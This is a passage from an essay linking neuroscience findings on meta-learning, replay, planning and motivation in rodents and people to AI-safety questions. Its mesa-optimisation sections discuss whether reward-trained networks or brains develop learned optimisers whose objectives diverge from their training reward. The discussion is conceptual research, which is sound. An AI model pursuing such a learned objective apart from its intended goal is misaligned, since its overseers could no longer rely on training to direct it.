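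These results are the best biological evidence for the theory, but they leave some gaps. Finding no detectable change in five expert mice does not prove that there was none. The protein blocks only one kind of plasticity, and Hattori and colleagues acknowledge that others could contribute. Synapses elsewhere, such as in the striatum, could also have changed from trial to trial in the expert mice. In the silencing experiment, the mice's use of past rewards largely recovered on the following trials. If activity in the orbitofrontal cortex had been the only record of recent rewards, silencing it should have erased that record, so other regions probably help to store it.

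The experiment doesn't show what trained the synapses, either. In the theory, dopamine trains them by carrying reward prediction errors. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton offer another possibility in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*. They gave mice a two-step task and found that dopamine reflected prediction errors based on knowledge of the task, as in Wang and Kurth-Nelson's networks. Rewards strongly affected the mice's later choices, but activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons when the outcome arrived did not.

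This supports the idea that an expert can learn from a reward without dopamine changing any synapses at that moment. It fits less well with the suggestion that dopamine signals the reward to the prefrontal cortex. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced their results with a model in which the cortex learns to track the hidden state of the task by predicting what it will observe, and the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, learn values and actions from reward prediction errors. In that model, reward does not build the part of the cortex that tracks the task. The cortex would learn to track it even if reward had no value, as long as there was something to predict.

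### Rats that learned a rule

Mice in Hattori and colleagues' task became better at following recent rewards. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) studied a more demanding case, in which recent rewards are misleading. Their preprint, *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, describes recordings from the medial prefrontal cortex of four rats in a maze with three patches, each with two places to get food. The rats had first learned the task with steady chances of reward. The researchers then made food less likely as a rat moved back and forth within a patch, and the patch recovered only when the rat went to another one.

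On the first day, the rats tended to stay in a patch until the food ran low. By days five to seven, they often left the best patch, made a short visit to a poorer one and came back, even if the poorer patch had just given them food. A learner that only repeated recently rewarded choices would probably not do this. In a model fitted to the rats' choices, the depletion factor started close to 1, meaning no depletion, and fell to near its true value of 0.8.

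The researchers could estimate from the neurons' activity how valuable switching patches was for the rat at a given moment. Early in training, this value fell after a reward, as if the reward meant the patch was good and the rat should stay. Later in training, it rose even after a reward, which makes sense if the patch is about to run out. In three of the four rats, the value of switching also came to reset more strongly when the rat entered a new patch, before it knew whether the patch held any food. The brain apparently used the rule to update its estimates without waiting for an outcome.

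Individual neurons carried about as much information on value late in training as they had at the start, but the way activity across the population moved over time changed, roughly as the theory predicts. Sun and colleagues did not measure or block changes at synapses, so they cannot show that slow plasticity caused the new pattern. They also did not silence the area, so the pattern could have reflected a rule learned elsewhere in the brain.

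### What is known about people

The human evidence is less direct. Behrens and colleagues' participants adjusted how fast they learned, and Daw and colleagues' participants had prediction errors that reflected the structure of the task. Meta-reinforcement learning can explain both findings, but neither study followed people while they acquired these abilities, and the participants may already have had them when they arrived. Wang and Kurth-Nelson assumed this when they trained their network on many degrees of change before testing it, to stand in for a lifetime of experience. The abilities could also come partly from evolved mechanisms, and earlier models of the brain included a special mechanism for adjusting its learning rate.

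A match between a network and a person is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a network trained to be nearly optimal at a task will behave like any person or animal that is good at it, even if they work differently inside. In *The reinforcement metalearner as a biologically plausible meta-learning framework*, Vriens, Horan and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism of a broader proposal to explain human thinking with networks that have learned to learn, arguing that such models are hard to interpret and hard to prove wrong, which limits their use in neuroscience. In their alternative, the medial prefrontal cortex monitors incoming reward and learns when to boost dopamine and norepinephrine, chemicals that make other brain systems work better. It learns to adjust settings for those systems and does not need to become a new learning algorithm.

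The stronger evidence therefore comes from mice and rats. It makes a similar process likely in people, whose prefrontal cortex is much larger, but the details could differ.

### Is this mesa-optimisation?

In 2020 Adam Scholl, writing for AI safety researchers, argued that the DeepMind results looked like a relatively clear example of mesa-optimisation. One learning algorithm had produced another inside a network, although the researchers had not set out to build the second. This seemed to require only memory, training by reward and a series of related tasks. If dopamine-based learning had produced a second learning algorithm in the prefrontal cortex in the same way, then the human brain, the best-known example of general intelligence, contained a learned optimiser, and AI systems might easily develop one too. Scholl treated this as tentative evidence and was puzzled that people did not go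 badly wrong more often if their brains contained such a system.

Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, objected that the result followed from basic theory. In a bandit problem, the network cannot see which arm is better and has to find out from the results of its choices. As in any problem with hidden information, a good policy must therefore depend on past choices and their results. Training by reward tends to find good policies, so training on bandits should be expected to produce a network that explores and then settles on the better arm. Shah was willing to call this a learned learning algorithm, but thought it gave almost no evidence that the network contained a search.

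For example, in a simple bandit, one arm might give a reward on 75% of trials and the other on 25%. A network could repeat a choice that was rewarded and switch after one that wasn't. This rule needs no memory beyond the last trial, and in the long run it earns a reward on 62.5% of trials, compared with 50% for always choosing left. The network would respond sensibly to feedback without searching over options or representing an objective.

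One reply was that networks of this kind appear to approximate Bayesian inference, combining all the evidence so far as probability theory recommends, rather than just repeating the last rewarded choice. In the same bandit, each reward from the left arm triples the odds that the left arm is the better one. After one such reward the probability rises from 50% to 75%, and after a second to 90%. Slow training in effect works out the learning strategy in advance and stores it in the weights, so the network can run it quickly later.

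This reply convincingly answers the claim that the network follows a crude rule, but a network can infer which side is better without doing any search. It can choose perfectly in this bandit by keeping one running count. It adds 1 for a reward on the left or a failure on the right, subtracts 1 for a failure on the left or a reward on the right, and chooses left whenever the count is above zero. Such a network would be a very good learner without comparing plans by how well they scored on an objective. A network that did compare plans would make the same choices, so researchers cannot tell from behaviour on the training problems which kind they have.

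Scholl also argued that a similar network, trained by reward, had learned to find its way out of mazes, and that it was hard to see how it could do this reliably without searching. Solving mazes is certainly better evidence of search than solving bandit tasks. However, a network could get out of many mazes by remembering where it had been and preferring unexplored turnings, which would mean searching the maze without searching through imagined plans. Some of the confusion came from the meaning of "search". Shah pointed out that if the term is broad enough to include any fast learning, then every generally intelligent system trained by reward is a mesa-optimiser by definition, and the experiments cannot make that more or less likely.

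Evan Hubinger also thought that the results were not evidence about what was happening inside the networks. In their 2019 paper, he and his colleagues had described work of this kind as the closest that machine learning had come to producing mesa-optimisers. These views are compatible, because a learned learning algorithm could be the most promising place to look for a learned optimiser even if nobody has found one there.

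Steven Byrnes doubted that a powerful optimiser would appear spontaneously when designers could build one in, as programmers did with the search routine of the Go program AlphaGo. This is partly why he prefers to call the brain a steered optimiser. The experiments on mice count against the strongest version of this doubt, since they show that plasticity within a lifetime improves how an animal learns from reward. But they are compatible with a weaker version, in which evolution built a general learner and experience adapted it to a task.

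### Does the fast learner have its own objective?

The results of the separation test are also mixed. In expert mice, blocking one kind of plasticity left fast learning intact, and silencing the orbitofrontal cortex removed most of the fast learning while the mice kept choosing. Fast learning is therefore separable from slow learning and from choice in general. But fast and slow learning share a network, as activity and synapses do in any brain area, and nobody has given the fast process a different target while the rest of the mouse continued to pursue water.

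The evidence for prediction is stronger in the rats than in the simulated bandit tasks. Before any food arrived, activity in the rats' prefrontal cortex reflected the likely state of the patch they had just entered, and it also predicted whether they would stay or leave. If that activity helps cause the choice, the learned process selects actions partly by their predicted results. Whether it does so by planning, meaning looking ahead through possible actions, is a separate question.

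The main difficulty is the target test. Slow training changes the network so that it earns more reward, and the fast process then finds out where the reward is, so both are directed at the same thing. The network's value estimate is an estimate of the reward that trained it, and training produces a good fit between the two. A learner can have its own way of learning without having its own aim, just as a student can develop a better way to revise for the same exam.

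The simulation of the rats' dopamine hints at how the two could separate. When the researchers altered the network's reward signal, its choices followed the altered signal, although the actual rewards had not changed. The weights were frozen, so nothing corrected this. To explain the choices, it is enough to suppose that training had built a rule for responding to the signal and that the rule kept working as before, though someone could also describe the network as pursuing the signal.

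An experiment on mice could similarly separate a reward from its signal. Suppose a click always accompanied water during training, and the researchers then made one spout click without giving water while the other gave water silently. A mouse that had learned to use clicks as a sign of reward might go to the clicking spout for a while. As with the light that used to signal food, the evidence that clicks had become a target would be stronger if the mouse also found new ways to produce them when it was not thirsty.

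In a living brain, slow learning would normally continue and might soon remove such a mismatch. Sun and colleagues' rats took only about five days to change how they learned from food. One participant in the 2020 discussion suggested that a person could slow this correction by avoiding the experiences that would cause it. An ascetic who avoids every temptation never gets the reward that would reinforce giving in, and gets approval from other ascetics for holding out. But approval is also rewarding, so the ascetic's prefrontal cortex may still be learning to get reward, in the form of approval.

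## How does the brain plan, and is planning itself learned?

Fast learning in the prefrontal cortex does not necessarily involve an internal search through possible actions or plans, which Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimiser. Neuroscientists have come closest to observing such a search in the hippocampus of rats.

### Replay in the hippocampus

Many neurons in a rat's hippocampus are place cells, each of which fires mostly when the rat is in one spot. Researchers can work out where the rat is by recording many of these cells together. But when the rat stops, the cells often fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path through places where the rat is not. Researchers call this replay. Forward replay runs ahead of the rat, and reverse replay runs back along the way it came. On a straight track, Kamran Diba and György Buzsáki found that 841 of 887 forward sequences came before a run,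 and 395 of 464 reverse sequences came after one.

A rat has many more memories than it could replay during a pause. In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a rule for which of them are worth replaying. In their theory, each replayed step updates the stored value of one action:

new value of the action = reward that followed + γ × V(next)

*Exploring replay* (2025) explains that such an update matters only if it changes what the animal would do. The usefulness of replaying a memory is gain × need. Gain is the extra reward per visit from the changed choice. Need is the number of times the animal expects to visit the place where it would make that choice, with later visits counting for less.

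Suppose a rat always picks the action with the higher stored value, and at a junction the left turn has a value of 5 and the right turn 3. A replay that raised the right turn's value to 9 would make the rat switch and get 9 instead of 5, a gain of 4. If the need for the junction is 0.5, the replay is worth 4 × 0.5 = 2. Raising the left turn's value from 5 to 7 would have no gain, since the rat already turns left. Lowering it to 1 would have a gain of 2, because the rat would turn right and get 3 instead of 1.

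Need is usually greatest just ahead of the animal, which explains forward replay before a run. After an unexpected reward, the values of the steps that led to it are out of date. This creates gain just behind the animal, which explains reverse replay. The rule also fits the finding that rats replay the path to a place where they received a shock and then avoid that place.

Under this rule, an animal would have to replay a memory to find out whether it was worth replaying, because the gain depends on the result of the update. Mattar and Daw proposed the rule to describe which memories would be best to replay and left open how a brain might find them. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* achieves nearly the same learning performance without calculating the gain, using only the layout of the space and the animal's past experience.

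Replay would be part of a search if its results affected what the rat did next. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) reanalysed recordings from rats that had to keep returning to a home location in a maze. The walls and the home location changed between sessions. The replayed paths mostly respected the new walls and passed through the home location more often than expected by chance. The rat's next move was more likely to match the first step of a replay that reached home than of one that did not. There was no such difference on trips to an unknown location, where the rat could not have known which replays had reached it. When a rat replayed several paths in a row without moving, the later ones were more likely to reach home.

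This looks like a search that improves as it goes on, but the recordings cannot rule out that the rat already intended to take the correct path, and so both replayed it and took it.

*Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After learning the outcome, they were more likely to replay paths they had not visited recently, which may help preserve the memory of those paths. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (2018) linked replay during rest to people's later success in revising their plans, though its brain scans were too slow to show the order of events within a replay. Some replay is therefore probably used for planning and some for preserving memories.

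### How far ahead people look, and where they stop

Searching every possible sequence of moves soon becomes impossible. With two options at each step, eight steps make 256 sequences, and chess offers about thirty moves at each turn. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) studied how people narrow this search. Forty-six people planned sequences of two to eight moves between six boxes on a screen. They made each move by pressing one of two keys, and each move won or lost a known amount. The largest win was always 140, and the largest loss was 140, 100 or 70, depending on the group.

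People tended to stop thinking about a sequence once it reached a large loss. Suppose one sequence loses 70 and then wins 140, for a total of 70, while another wins 20 and then loses 20, for a total of 0. Someone who stops at the large loss values the first sequence at −70 and chooses the second.

A model that searched every sequence to the end correctly predicted 77% of people's choices. A model that searched ahead but sometimes stopped early did much better than a model of habits. Forty of the 46 people were more likely to stop searching after a large loss than elsewhere, a pattern called pruning. People also weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but this did not account for the pruning. The best model, which included pruning and a tendency to choose boxes that had paid off before, predicted 91% of choices.

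In the group with a loss of 140, pruning did not worsen people's results, because an equally good route always avoided the loss. People in the group with a loss of 70 pruned just as readily, even though pruning worsened their results the most. Huys and colleagues therefore regard pruning as Pavlovian, like the pigeons' pecking at a light that cancelled their grain. If they are right, an inflexible response with no goal of its own can shape a search from inside. People with more symptoms of low mood, all within the healthy range, pruned more after large losses.

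van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a board game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a grid of 4 by 9 squares. Their model gives each position a quick score based on patterns such as three in a row. It then explores the most promising continuations, drops the poor ones and sometimes overlooks a pattern. Fitted to 40 people, it predicted about 41% of moves exactly, far above chance. In another experiment, the squares that the model explored resembled those that players looked at, with a correlation of about 0.54. This is useful evidence because the researchers had not fitted the model to eye movements.

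The model matched people best when it searched four to six moves ahead, counting both players' moves. That figure probably overstates how far people consciously plan, because the model plans later moves only loosely and often keeps searching after its choice has settled. The estimates fell with a more sensible stopping rule. The effect of practice was more robust. Over five sessions, 30 players' estimated depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, and their ratings rose by 90 points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Depth also grew with practice among 1,000 people who played on their phones.

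People therefore do search, at least over seconds and in games, which the choices in the two-step task could not establish. The search is selective and, like the chess program's, uses a score for each outcome. Learning changes how well it works.

### An errand with one subgoal

Few plans consist only of single actions. Hierarchical reinforcement learning adds subroutines to the actions that a learner can choose. Each subroutine has a subgoal and its own learned policy for reaching it. Reaching the subgoal produces pseudo-reward, an internal signal that trains only the subroutine. Unlike a practised chunk of movements, a subroutine can take a different route when something blocks the usual one, so it is a better candidate for a goal-directed subsystem.

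Suppose a person wants to post a letter and has to buy a stamp first. The shop is four minutes away, and the postbox is six minutes beyond it. Posting the letter gives 20 units of reward, each minute of walking subtracts 1, and getting the stamp gives 10 units of pseudo-reward. At the start, the errand has a value of 20 − 10 = 10 and the stamp subroutine has a value of 10 − 4 = 6.

Before setting out, the person hears that the shop has moved. No reward arrives at that moment, so without discounting, each prediction error is the new value minus the old one.

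| Walk to the new shop | Walk from there to the postbox | Error for the errand | Error for the stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 3 minutes | 0 | −3 |
| 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 0 | +2 |
| 4 minutes | 3 minutes | +3 | 0 |
| 7 minutes | 6 minutes | −3 | −3 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produces errors only for the errand. The news in the first two rows changes nothing about posting the letter, so a brain response to it would suggest that the brain treats getting the stamp as a subgoal. The person's route alone would not show this, because a learner without subgoals could usually take the same steps.

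Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a video game with this structure. People steered a truck to a package and then to a house. Sometimes the package jumped farther from the truck without changing the length of the whole journey, as in the first row of the table. In nine people, these jumps produced a brain wave like the one that follows bad news about reward. In brain scans of 30 others, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, increased with the added distance to the package. In another 14 people, activity increased in the right nucleus accumbens, which often responds to unexpectedly good news about reward, when the package jumped closer to the truck.

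The brain signals seem to have tracked a subgoal that had no reward of its own. If people had enjoyed picking up the package, ordinary reward prediction errors would explain the results. To test this, the researchers let 22 people choose between two packages. The total length of the journey strongly affected their choices, but the distance to the package had almost no effect. If collecting a package had been rewarding in itself, people should have preferred the one they could reach sooner.

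A follow-up makes these signals harder to interpret. In *Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex* (2018), Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues scanned 30 people while the package sometimes jumped closer. Medial prefrontal activity increased, as it had when the package jumped farther away. A signal that trained a subroutine would have to differ between good and bad news, so this region may instead respond to a change in progress in either direction. The nucleus accumbens did not respond this time, although the group was twice as large as before. When the subgoal and the goal both produced errors, medial prefrontal activity reflected only the error for the goal.

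*Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* (2014) connects such hierarchies with planning. It recalls William James's idea that people deliberate only occasionally, mainly to choose among habitual actions and start them. For example, such a planner could decide to buy a stamp and leave the walking to habit.

### Neurons that track progress

To study how the brain keeps track of a series of goals, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, taught 13 mice to collect water from four places in a fixed order and then start again from the first. The places changed between tasks, but the four-step loop stayed the same. With experience, mice that had just found the fourth place in a new task often went straight back to the first, although they had never made that trip.

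In seven of the mice, 74% of the recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex responded to the mouse's progress towards the next water. Some fired early in the trip, some in the middle and some near the end. Their firing pattern stretched on long trips and shrank on short ones, and stayed much the same when the water moved. Some of these neurons also fired at a fixed point in the loop after a particular step, such as a visit to one corner. Together, these neurons could hold the whole sequence of coming steps.

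The mice received water at every stop, so the experiment provides no evidence about subgoals without reward. It is more informative about whether each goal has its own mechanism. A neuron that fired when the mouse had almost reached one of the four places also fired when it had almost reached the others. Sun and colleagues found something similar in rats, whose prefrontal activity followed a common pattern as they progressed towards different food sites. We should expect this if one mechanism pursues a series of targets. If each target had its own mechanism, more neurons should track progress towards only one place.

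### Learning when to think

Mattar and Daw's rule concerns which memories to replay, but an animal must also decide whether to stop and think, since thinking takes time. Jensen and colleagues studied this decision by extending the kind of network that Wang and Kurth-Nelson had used as a model of the prefrontal cortex. At each step, the network could either move through a maze or run a simulation, in which it imagined up to eight of its own moves and predicted where they would lead. The result of the simulation became part of the network's next input. A real move took 400 milliseconds and a simulation took 120.

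The researchers built in the ability to simulate, but the network learned through training to model the maze, decide when to simulate and use the result. After eight million practice episodes, it simulated on about 30% of its steps. It became more likely to take the first step of an imagined path if that path reached the goal, and less likely if it didn't. The learned timing was useful, since the network earned less reward when the researchers prevented it from simulating or made it simulate equally often but at random times.

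Ninety-four people solved the same mazes online. Like the network, they spent longer thinking when they were far from the goal and before the first move of a trip. But the network's tendency to simulate correlated only modestly with people's thinking time, at an average of 0.186, or about 3% of the variation. Distance to the goal alone had a stronger correlation, 0.272, and when the researchers controlled for distance, the network's correlation fell to 0.070. The model makes a sensible trade-off between thinking and acting, and people seem to make a similar one, but most of the variation in their thinking time has other causes.

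### Built in, reinforced or borrowed from other people?

People contain something close to a mesa-optimiser if reward learning built the brain's search routine, but if the genome supplied that routine, people learn only what to search for and some of how to search well.

Steven Byrnes holds that the brain's design for planning is innate. In his account, the cortex learns a model of the world by predicting what it will sense, and another learning process, trained by innate signals, estimates how promising each thought is. Promising thoughts persist, and new ones replace the rest. For example, a person who once loved a certain cake may idly think of it, then of a bakery, then decide to order the cake. Each thought seems more promising than the last because it is closer to actually getting the cake.

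A reader objected that the brain should then prefer daydreaming about cake to looking for a cash machine, since the daydream brings the cake to mind more vividly. Byrnes replied that the brain must have signals that distinguish workable plans from fantasies, and that people learn very early in life which of the two tends to lead to good things. So even in this account of an innate planner, an important part of planning is learned.

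Shard theory gives reward learning a larger role. In this theory, a child first learns simple responses while its brain also learns to predict the world. Some of the computations that lead to action happen to use those predictions, and the brain becomes more likely to repeat the ones that bring reward. Repeated reward would gradually turn a few useful planning tricks into a general skill that serves whatever the child already wanted.

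A more sceptical view is that most long-term human behaviour that looks planned involves little planning. School leavers compare universities because people around them do so at that age, and someone orders a cake a week ahead because they have picked up the custom. Since the cake arrives long after the phone call, sceptics doubt that reward could have taught the person to make the call. They argue that people learn such behaviour through others' approval, and that it looks purposeful because cultures have kept the customs that work.

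The delay is less of a problem than it seems, because a model-based chooser needs to know only that bakeries deliver cakes and that the cake is good, and it can learn these facts separately. Adams and Dickinson's rats combined two such facts when they stopped pressing a lever for food that had made them ill. But the sceptics are probably right that people learn many such facts, and many complete plans, from one another. The laboratory evidence barely tests their claim, because it comes from mazes that last 20 seconds and games that last minutes. A better test would be to block the customary plan and see whether people work out another that nobody had shown them.

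Deciding between Byrnes and shard theory is harder. The network needed millions of episodes, whereas people did well in the mazes as soon as they had read the instructions. Jensen and colleagues suggest that people bring a general planning routine to each new task and only have to supply a model of that task. The routine could be innate or learned in childhood. Planning depth grows with practice, which also fits both views, since practice can improve an innate ability. Ma, Phaneuf and colleagues, in *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning*, gave four-in-a-row to people aged 8 to 25 and found that the components of planning develop along different paths. That counts against a planner that is complete at birth, but brains mature as well as learn, and age alone cannot distinguish maturation from learning.

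In principle, researchers could raise animals in surroundings where planning never helped, and then give them a problem where it did. If the animals planned at once, planning would be largely innate. If they had to build it up from simpler responses, that would support shard theory. For now, the most plausible view is that brains inherit some ability to run through imagined sequences, and learn when to use it, how far ahead to look and how to interpret the results.

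### What becomes of the stamp?

A subgoal such as getting the stamp passes some of the tests for a learned goal-directed subsystem. While the subgoal is active, the brain represents a particular outcome and can choose actions because they lead to it. That outcome also differs from the reward at the end of the errand, and a person might walk some distance away from the postbox to get the stamp.

The evidence that a subgoal has its own target, or is separate from the rest of the planner, is much weaker. The players' choices between packages depended on the whole journey, so the package mattered to them only as a step towards the house. When news about the subgoal and the goal arrived at the same time, the medial prefrontal cortex responded to the goal. The mice used the same neurons to track progress towards each new place. Nobody has silenced one subgoal while leaving the rest of the plan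 intact, but the evidence so far suggests that a subgoal is a temporary setting of a shared planner.

The same errand can be used to test whether the person wants the stamp only for the letter. Suppose the person learns, halfway to the shop, that the letter no longer needs to go. If the stamp was only a setting, the person turns round, perhaps after a few more steps out of habit. If the person still wanted the stamp, found the shop shut and went looking for another, that would suggest that the stamp had become worth having apart from the letter, as it is for a collector, although the collector may be using the same planner to find it.

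## How do people come to want things for their own sake?

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that many adult motives begin as means to something else but can come to motivate a person on their own, even after the original reason is gone. He called this functional autonomy. For example, someone who started collecting stamps as a child to please a grandparent may still collect them decades after the grandparent's death. Allport's own examples included a former sailor who longs for the sea, a miser who keeps piling up useless money, and a workman who still works carefully when neither security nor praise depends on it.

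This question matters for the target test because a learned part of the brain has a goal of its own only if it is directed at something other than the reward that trained it. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes a planner that knows what each action leads to and how good each outcome is in itself. A planner who likes chocolate might give chocolate a value of 10 and the fridge a value of 0, and still open the fridge to get the chocolate. The fridge is then only a means, but it would become an end if learning gave it a positive value of its own.

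### Rewards by association

Conditioned reinforcement is one way people might come to want things for their own sake. A rat sees a light shortly before it gets food. Later it finds a lever that turns on the light but brings no food, and it presses the lever repeatedly. The rat may want the light for its own sake, or it may press only in the hope of food, as a person opens a fridge in the hope of chocolate.

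Parkinson and colleagues ruled out that explanation in an experiment that Rigoli describes. They taught rats that a cue came before sugar solution, then made the sugar unwanted by pairing it with illness. The rats still pressed a lever for the cue. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself and that the rats treated it as an end when planning. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because a stored value could also explain the pressing, as it could for the light that used to signal food.

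Animals may keep responding to a cue after food loses its value if the cue is only indirectly linked to the food. In an experiment by Robert Rescorla, animals learned that a visual cue came before food, and then that a tone came before the visual cue, with no food in this second stage. When the food lost its value, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but kept responding to the tone. Similarly, a child who gets cake for good marks, and good marks for neat handwriting, might still care about neatness after losing interest in cake. But Rescorla measured reactions to the tone, and nobody has tested whether animals would work to hear it after the food had lost its value.

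The brain may handle means and ends differently. Rigoli cites an experiment on rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex. The results suggest that this area helps rats work for a cue as a means to a reward, but that they don't need it to value the cue itself. Rigoli also suggests that evolution might have favored brains that turn means into ends because calculating every consequence takes too long. It can be better to pursue something that usually leads to reward without working out how, as a chess player might try to win a rook without foreseeing the checkmate.

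People may also adopt ends by watching others. In a study by Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek, children aged three to five did no better at a task when correct answers earned them small plastic discs. After they watched other children receive discs, the discs did improve their performance, even though the children had never exchanged one for anything. Rigoli considers studies of this kind the best evidence that people can adopt an end just by seeing others pursue it. However, the children might have guessed that the discs were useful for something, since other children were getting them.

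### Finding out what is good when hungry

A planner also has to learn how good an outcome is in different bodily states. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes hungry rats that learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. The rats did more of the action that had earned sugar solution only if they had already drunk the solution while thirsty.

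Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine call this incentive learning. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment by Balleine in which rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. When they later became hungry, they pressed no more than before, unless they had eaten that food while hungry. Similar results hold for warmth, sexual rewards and the effects of drugs. Similarly, a person who has only drunk coffee when wide awake might not think to make some when tired.

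Even the connection between hunger and looking for food seems to be partly learned. Burton and Balleine cite evidence that food-deprived rat pups do not search for food unless they have eaten while deprived before, and that the same is true of thirsty rats and water. They propose that eating or drinking produces an emotional response, which the brain attaches to its representation of the food or drink. When the animal later makes a plan, it uses the value it has experienced, which a change in its body does not directly update.

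This is compatible with devaluation experiments, in which rats work less for a food after eating their fill of it. The rats eat the food as they become full, so they have a chance to learn that it is no longer so good.

Incentive learning therefore means that a planned goal can differ from what would now be rewarding. In other work by Balleine that Rigoli reviews, rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry pressed just as often when full, as long as no food came. When pressing did bring food, the full rats stopped after a few trials, so eating the food while full was enough to update their goal. If the goal had become independent of reward, they should have kept pressing.

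### The lever that predicted salt

Some wants change before any chance to learn. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes slid out of the wall with a sound, and a tube in the rat's mouth then delivered salt solution about three times as salty as seawater. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever came before sugar solution, which the rats liked, and a third was followed by nothing.

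After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe shortage of salt, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the salt lever slid out but no salt followed. The first time it appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day, although pressing had never done anything. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Several days later, with their salt levels back to normal, the rats partly went back to avoiding the salt lever, although they had not tasted such strong salt solution in the meantime.

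A stored value cannot easily explain this. Every earlier experience with the lever had been unpleasant, so its value should have been negative, and a temporal-difference learner would have had to taste the salt in the new state before that value could rise. Homeostatic theories of reward explain why salt would taste good in the new state, but the rats approached the lever before they had tasted any in that state.

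Robinson and Berridge explain the result using incentive salience, the pull that a reward or its cue exerts at a given moment. This kind of "wanting" is different from enjoying the reward and from judging it worth having. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates, who argued that cues take on some of the attraction of the rewards they predict, and that the attraction depends on the body's present state. Robinson and Berridge describe the lever's change in attraction with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009):

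pull of the cue = learned reward + log κ + γ × value of what comes next

Here κ (kappa) represents the current state of the brain and body, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the learned reward for the salt lever is −2 and nothing of value comes next. In the normal state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the pull is −2. If a salt shortage raises log κ to 5, the pull becomes 3, and the rat approaches a lever that it previously had reason only to avoid.

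However, if κ affected every cue equally, the third lever, with its learned reward of 0, would then have a pull of 5, yet the rats continued to ignore it. The change must therefore apply only to cues for salt, so the brain must have stored which lever signaled salt, separately from how unpleasant the salt had been. Robinson and Berridge accept this and say that the rats used a sensory memory of saltiness. This also fits earlier experiments in which, according to Zhang and colleagues, rats short of salt for the first time sought out a sour or bitter flavor that had once come mixed with salt.

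It is less clear which brain signals produce the change. When salt-depleted rats saw the lever, a marker of recent activity increased in the nucleus accumbens and in the midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect rats' appetite for salt. That experiment did not test how strongly a cue attracts rats, so dopamine could still affect that attraction.

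### Why could the rats do it with salt and not with sugar water?

The rats in the thirst experiment worked harder for the sugar solution only after they had drunk it while thirsty, whereas the rats in the salt experiment didn't need that kind of experience. Burton and Balleine's explanation is that Pavlovian responses, such as approaching a lever, connect directly to states like hunger and salt shortage, while planned actions don't.

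In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Steven Byrnes proposes instead that the learning parts of the brain send two kinds of prediction to the Steering Subsystem, the innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. One is a general estimate of how well things are going, learned from past experience. The other consists of specific forecasts of bodily events, such as "salt is about to arrive". The Steering Subsystem has a built-in rule that salt is good when the body lacks it. In his account, the rats' forecast of salt stayed the same throughout the experiment, but after the injections the Steering Subsystem responded to it with approval instead of disgust.

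For this to work, the forecast has to be active when the animal is deciding what to do. Byrnes suggests that specific forecasts fade over a few seconds or a few intermediate steps, while the general estimate can reach much further ahead. The salt arrived eight seconds after the lever appeared, as soon as the lever withdrew. In the thirst experiment, the rats had to press the lever, walk to a tray and open a flap before they could drink. Looking at the lever might not have produced a strong enough forecast of drinking for the innate rule about thirst to act on.

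One of Balleine's results supports this. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry still pressed often when full, but seldom opened the flap to get it. They seemed not to discover that they didn't want the food until they were about to eat it. Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick that night. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for watermelon, and he felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls.

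Byrnes thinks another explanation of the salt result is possible but less likely. The rats had probably been slightly short of salt at some time, and their ordinary food must have contained some. They could have learned that mildly salty food was good at such times and generalised this to the salt solution. Something like this may have happened with thirst. When experimenters used a weaker sugar solution, rats worked harder for it as soon as they were thirsty, perhaps because it tasted like the water they had drunk when thirsty before. Byrnes added in 2026 that, at least in people, some forecasts of bodily events probably reach further into the future than the watermelon story suggests.

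On either of the main accounts, the brain computes some wants afresh from a prediction of what is coming and the present state of the body. This is useful when a need is rare and dangerous, since an animal that had to learn the value of salt by trial and error might die first. It also means that a sudden, strong desire for something new need not come from a learned goal-seeker. The rats had learned what the lever predicted, but the want came from evolution, and it followed the body's needs more closely than a stored value could have. (The same mechanism may contribute to craving in addiction.)

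### Being told what to want

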